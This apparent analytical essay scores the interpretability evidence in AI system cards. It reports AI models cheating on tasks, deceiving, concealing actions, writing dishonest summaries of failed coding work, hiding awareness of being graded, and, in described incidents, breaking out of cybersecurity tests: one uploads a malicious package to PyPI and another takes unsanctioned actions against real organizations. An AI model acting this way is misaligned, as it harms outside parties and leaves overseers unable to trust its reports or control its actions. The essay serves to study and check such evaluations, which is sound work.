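If post-training had given the model a goal that deception helps achieve, the post-trained model should deceive more often than the pretrained one. Anthropic tested something close to this by taking transcripts in which a post-trained model had misbehaved, cutting them off just before the misconduct, and having both the pretrained model and the final model continue them.

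Cheating on tasks and overeager behavior increased the most with post-training. Deception, concealment and destructive actions decreased modestly. The decrease in deception is more interesting because Anthropic had selected transcripts in which a post-trained model misbehaved, a choice that should favor finding more misconduct after post-training.

Anthropic points out that the pretrained model's rate of misconduct isn't a clean baseline for this comparison. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so a transcript that already looks slightly dishonest may lead it to write something dishonest.

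Anthropic also compared activations and found that emotion vectors were about as active in the pretrained model as in the final one, while vectors for rigorous personalities became more active with training. The researchers found no clear relationship between how much an SAE feature's activity changed during post-training and the effect of steering with it. A simple text search of the training data for key phrases or commands was sometimes more informative, and it found examples that had rewarded closely related behavior. This suggests that some of the misconduct consists of specific learned habits that can be explained without a hidden goal.

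Section 4.5 does not report how active the "strategic manipulation" feature is when the pretrained model reads the same transcript, which would be the most useful comparison for the headlines.

### The scorecard

A row in this table counts as reported if section 4.5 meets the form's minimum for at least one feature that Anthropic relies on:

| Item | Score | What section 4.5 contains |
|---|---|---|
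| Claim | Partly reported | Captions name the feature and the action, but the tests used various early versions of the model, and the kind of claim shifts |
| Concept list | Partly reported | Five areas named, with later additions acknowledged. No full list, and no mark showing which features were additions |
| Search counts | Not found | "A few examples (out of many more)" |
| Label | Not found | Strongest examples for the features, but no precision on random samples |
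| Coverage | Partly reported | Layer and training stage of the SAE, and one concept it may lack. No variance explained |
| Baselines | Partly reported | The pretrained model, ordinary coding transcripts and control vectors, but no random features for the monitoring examples |
| Causal tests | Reported | A curve of steering strengths in both directions for "unsafe and risky code". None for the guilt or "strategic manipulation" features |
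| Blind audit | Not found | |
| Null results | Partly reported | No SAE evidence of grader awareness, and failed attempts to explain the effects of training |
| Falsification | Not found | |
| Disagreements | Not found | Conflicts between tools, but not between people |
| Withheld details | Partly reported | Some steering results "not shown", and the verbalizer's training left for a later paper |

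In total, one item is reported, six are partly reported and five were not found. Anthropic had no such form to follow, and it described the monitored episodes as case studies. It was also candid about several limits, including that it had not seen the cover-up behavior in the final model and that its results from early versions might not represent that model.

Search counts and label accuracy are the most serious omissions. The pipeline must have produced the counts, and Anthropic would have needed to test labels only for the few features it discusses by name.

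Where the measurements are missing, more cautious wording would let Anthropic report the finding and make clear how far readers can rely on it. For the emptied files, Anthropic could have written, "A feature whose strongest examples concern guilt was unusually active while the model planned to empty the files. We have not measured how often this label is right in coding transcripts."

### What later system cards report

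Anthropic used the monitoring method again in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, citing the Mythos Preview card as precedent. Its joint card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on June 9, 2026, did include rates. According to a summary by the company Digital Applied (2026), interpretability tools detected hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking. This awareness reportedly affected how the model presented its work, for example by making it hedge more, but not the code itself.

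A rate is far more informative than an anecdote, but it depends on the accuracy of the detector. If $q$ is the share of episodes that the detector flags, $r$ its recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the true share is

$$b = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

The same 24% can therefore mean very different things:

| Recall | False-alarm rate | True share when the detector flags 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 35% |
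| 90% | 1% | 26% |
| 90% | 20% | 6% |

The June card also reports a direct measure of the coding assistant's misconduct. Anthropic asked models to summarize coding sessions with failing tests and unfinished features. Digital Applied reports that the share of dishonest summaries was 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.0% for Mythos 5, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures support a claim about the models' conduct without relying on sparse autoencoder features, and readers can compare them across models.

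In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic made a reassuring claim about the model's goals. It reported that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that these actions were aimed at completing the user's task rather than at any independent goal. Monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception and no sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Reassuring claims need the same evidence as alarming ones. If the monitoring can't detect strategic deception across many conversations, finding none is little evidence about whether it occurs.

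### Evidence from real incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic initially said the models had appeared to believe their targets were part of a simulation. In September, it revised that account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

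The September assessment relies mainly on reading the model's reasoning, asking it follow-up questions, and resampling its actions from edited transcripts. Its main tools for reading activations are NLAs and the template lens (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. SAE features are no longer among the primary tools.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Over nearly 1,900 actions, it found a way to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that its environment was simulated. The investigators wanted to know whether it had made an honest mistake:

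| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Show each tool output to separate copies of the model, without the context | They judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. The model in the incident had clearly done so for about 1% |
| Add signs of a real system just before the model committed to the upload | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but actions outside the sandbox stayed at about 45% |
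| State outright that the host is on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fell to zero |
| Look for hedging words with the T-lens | Slightly elevated at 11.6% of positions in sentences calling the environment simulated, against 8.2% in a matched control |
| Read NLA explanations | 44 of the 234 actions that called the environment simulated (19%) carried a signal that it was real |

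The first three tests don't require interpreting activations, and they provide most of the evidence that the model's reasoning was biased. Anthropic considers the last two inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. To interpret the 19%, readers would need the corresponding rate from a run on a network that really was simulated.

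Anthropic also searched for signs of rationalization in the model's answers to follow-up questions. It counted an answer only if at least 3 of 5 NLA runs showed the signal on at least ten tokens, and 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) met this threshold. Anthropic noted that an NLA phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may merely describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

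In another incident, an internal research model attacked systems that it thought were part of its exercise. When asked later whether it would continue if it knew a target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers, but continued with its task in 210 of those. Ten of the 210 showed a stable rationalization signal. Anthropic found no such signal in answers where the model acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. Comparing the two groups is the right kind of control, but its strength depends on how many answers are in the second group. If the comparison used only the other 15 of the 225, there would be about a 48% chance of finding no signal even if rationalization were equally common in both groups ($0.952^{15}$).

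The most informative experiment about this model's motives was behavioral. Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When resampled from the point where its original target disappeared, the model quit within four turns every time. A model that wanted to attack real systems for its own reasons would have had no reason to quit. The result fits a simpler explanation, that the model was trying to complete its assignment and originally had no approved way to stop.

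Anthropic also reported that it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and that Claude reviewed the 9.2 million the scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents, the three from July and one that Anthropic had discovered in August, and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is a useful check, although it is compatible with a recall as low as 47%. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR will have access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

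Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, which arose in the UK AI Security Institute's own testing. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic published its assessment alongside an independent report from the institute, so readers have the total number of runs and a second account of the events.

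### Priorities at the end of 2026

Claims based on model internals are likely to become more common. Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into understandable parts. The team now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

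One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. He also observes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Labels are most persuasive on that question, and outside checks are hardest to find.

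OpenAI's study of persona features made an effect claim comparable to Anthropic's and would score better on baselines, but it examined misconduct the researchers had deliberately induced. Google DeepMind's negative results concerned users' intentions rather than the model's aims.

The tools are also changing. In June 2026, Anthropic was still publishing research on new kinds of SAE, including one that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation. By October, it had released an improved version of its Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The new version groups similar activations, fits a separate readout to each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. Like an NLA, the lens needs no feature labels, but a developer who reports that "deceive" appeared in the readout still has to say how often it appears when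 nobody is deceiving anyone.
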